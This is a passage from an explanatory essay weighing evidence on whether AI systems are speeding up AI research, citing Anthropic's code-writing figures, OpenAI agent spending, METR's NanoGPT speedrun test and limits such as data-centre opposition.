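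The index does not measure speed. If the 26 per cent took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. It could go much faster than that, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or more slowly, if people spend their time checking its work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and nobody outside the company has checked the result.

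Checking has already become a bottleneck. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people could not review the code as fast as Claude produced it. AI might eventually review the code too, but somebody would first have to be confident that it could.

Willison (2026) describes a chart from a September OpenAI report in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are worth paying for, but the spending doesn't show how many discoveries they make.

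The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, gives a more direct test. So far, 82 improvements have made the training 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports METR's very uncertain estimate that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1 per cent improvement. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already improved about 77 times, and the models made only small contributions.

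This is what we would expect if AI mainly finds the easier improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that many observers think agents reach only the low-hanging fruit. If so, AI will look most useful when a company first applies it to a problem, and later gains will be smaller than its early success suggests. But the next model may be able to find harder improvements, so a poor result in one contest doesn't show how far AI will get.

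Even real acceleration might be confined to a few fields. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI could become very good at work that computers can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics, without improving as fast at other valuable work. AI could then speed up its own development for a time while the rest of the economy changed slowly. Davidson's full loop also requires the rest of the economy to grow, to pay for more machines.

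Opponents could also restrict the supply of computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. People who oppose data centres can slow AI research even if they don't object to it, because researchers need the computers inside.

Anthropic has considered that progress might stall, either because energy and chips run short or because its exponential curves turn out to be S-shaped. The Decoder reports that the company thinks this unlikely because none of the curves has begun to flatten. This is weak evidence, since an S-shaped curve looks exponential at first, and von Foerster's population curve still looked sound fifteen years after he published it.
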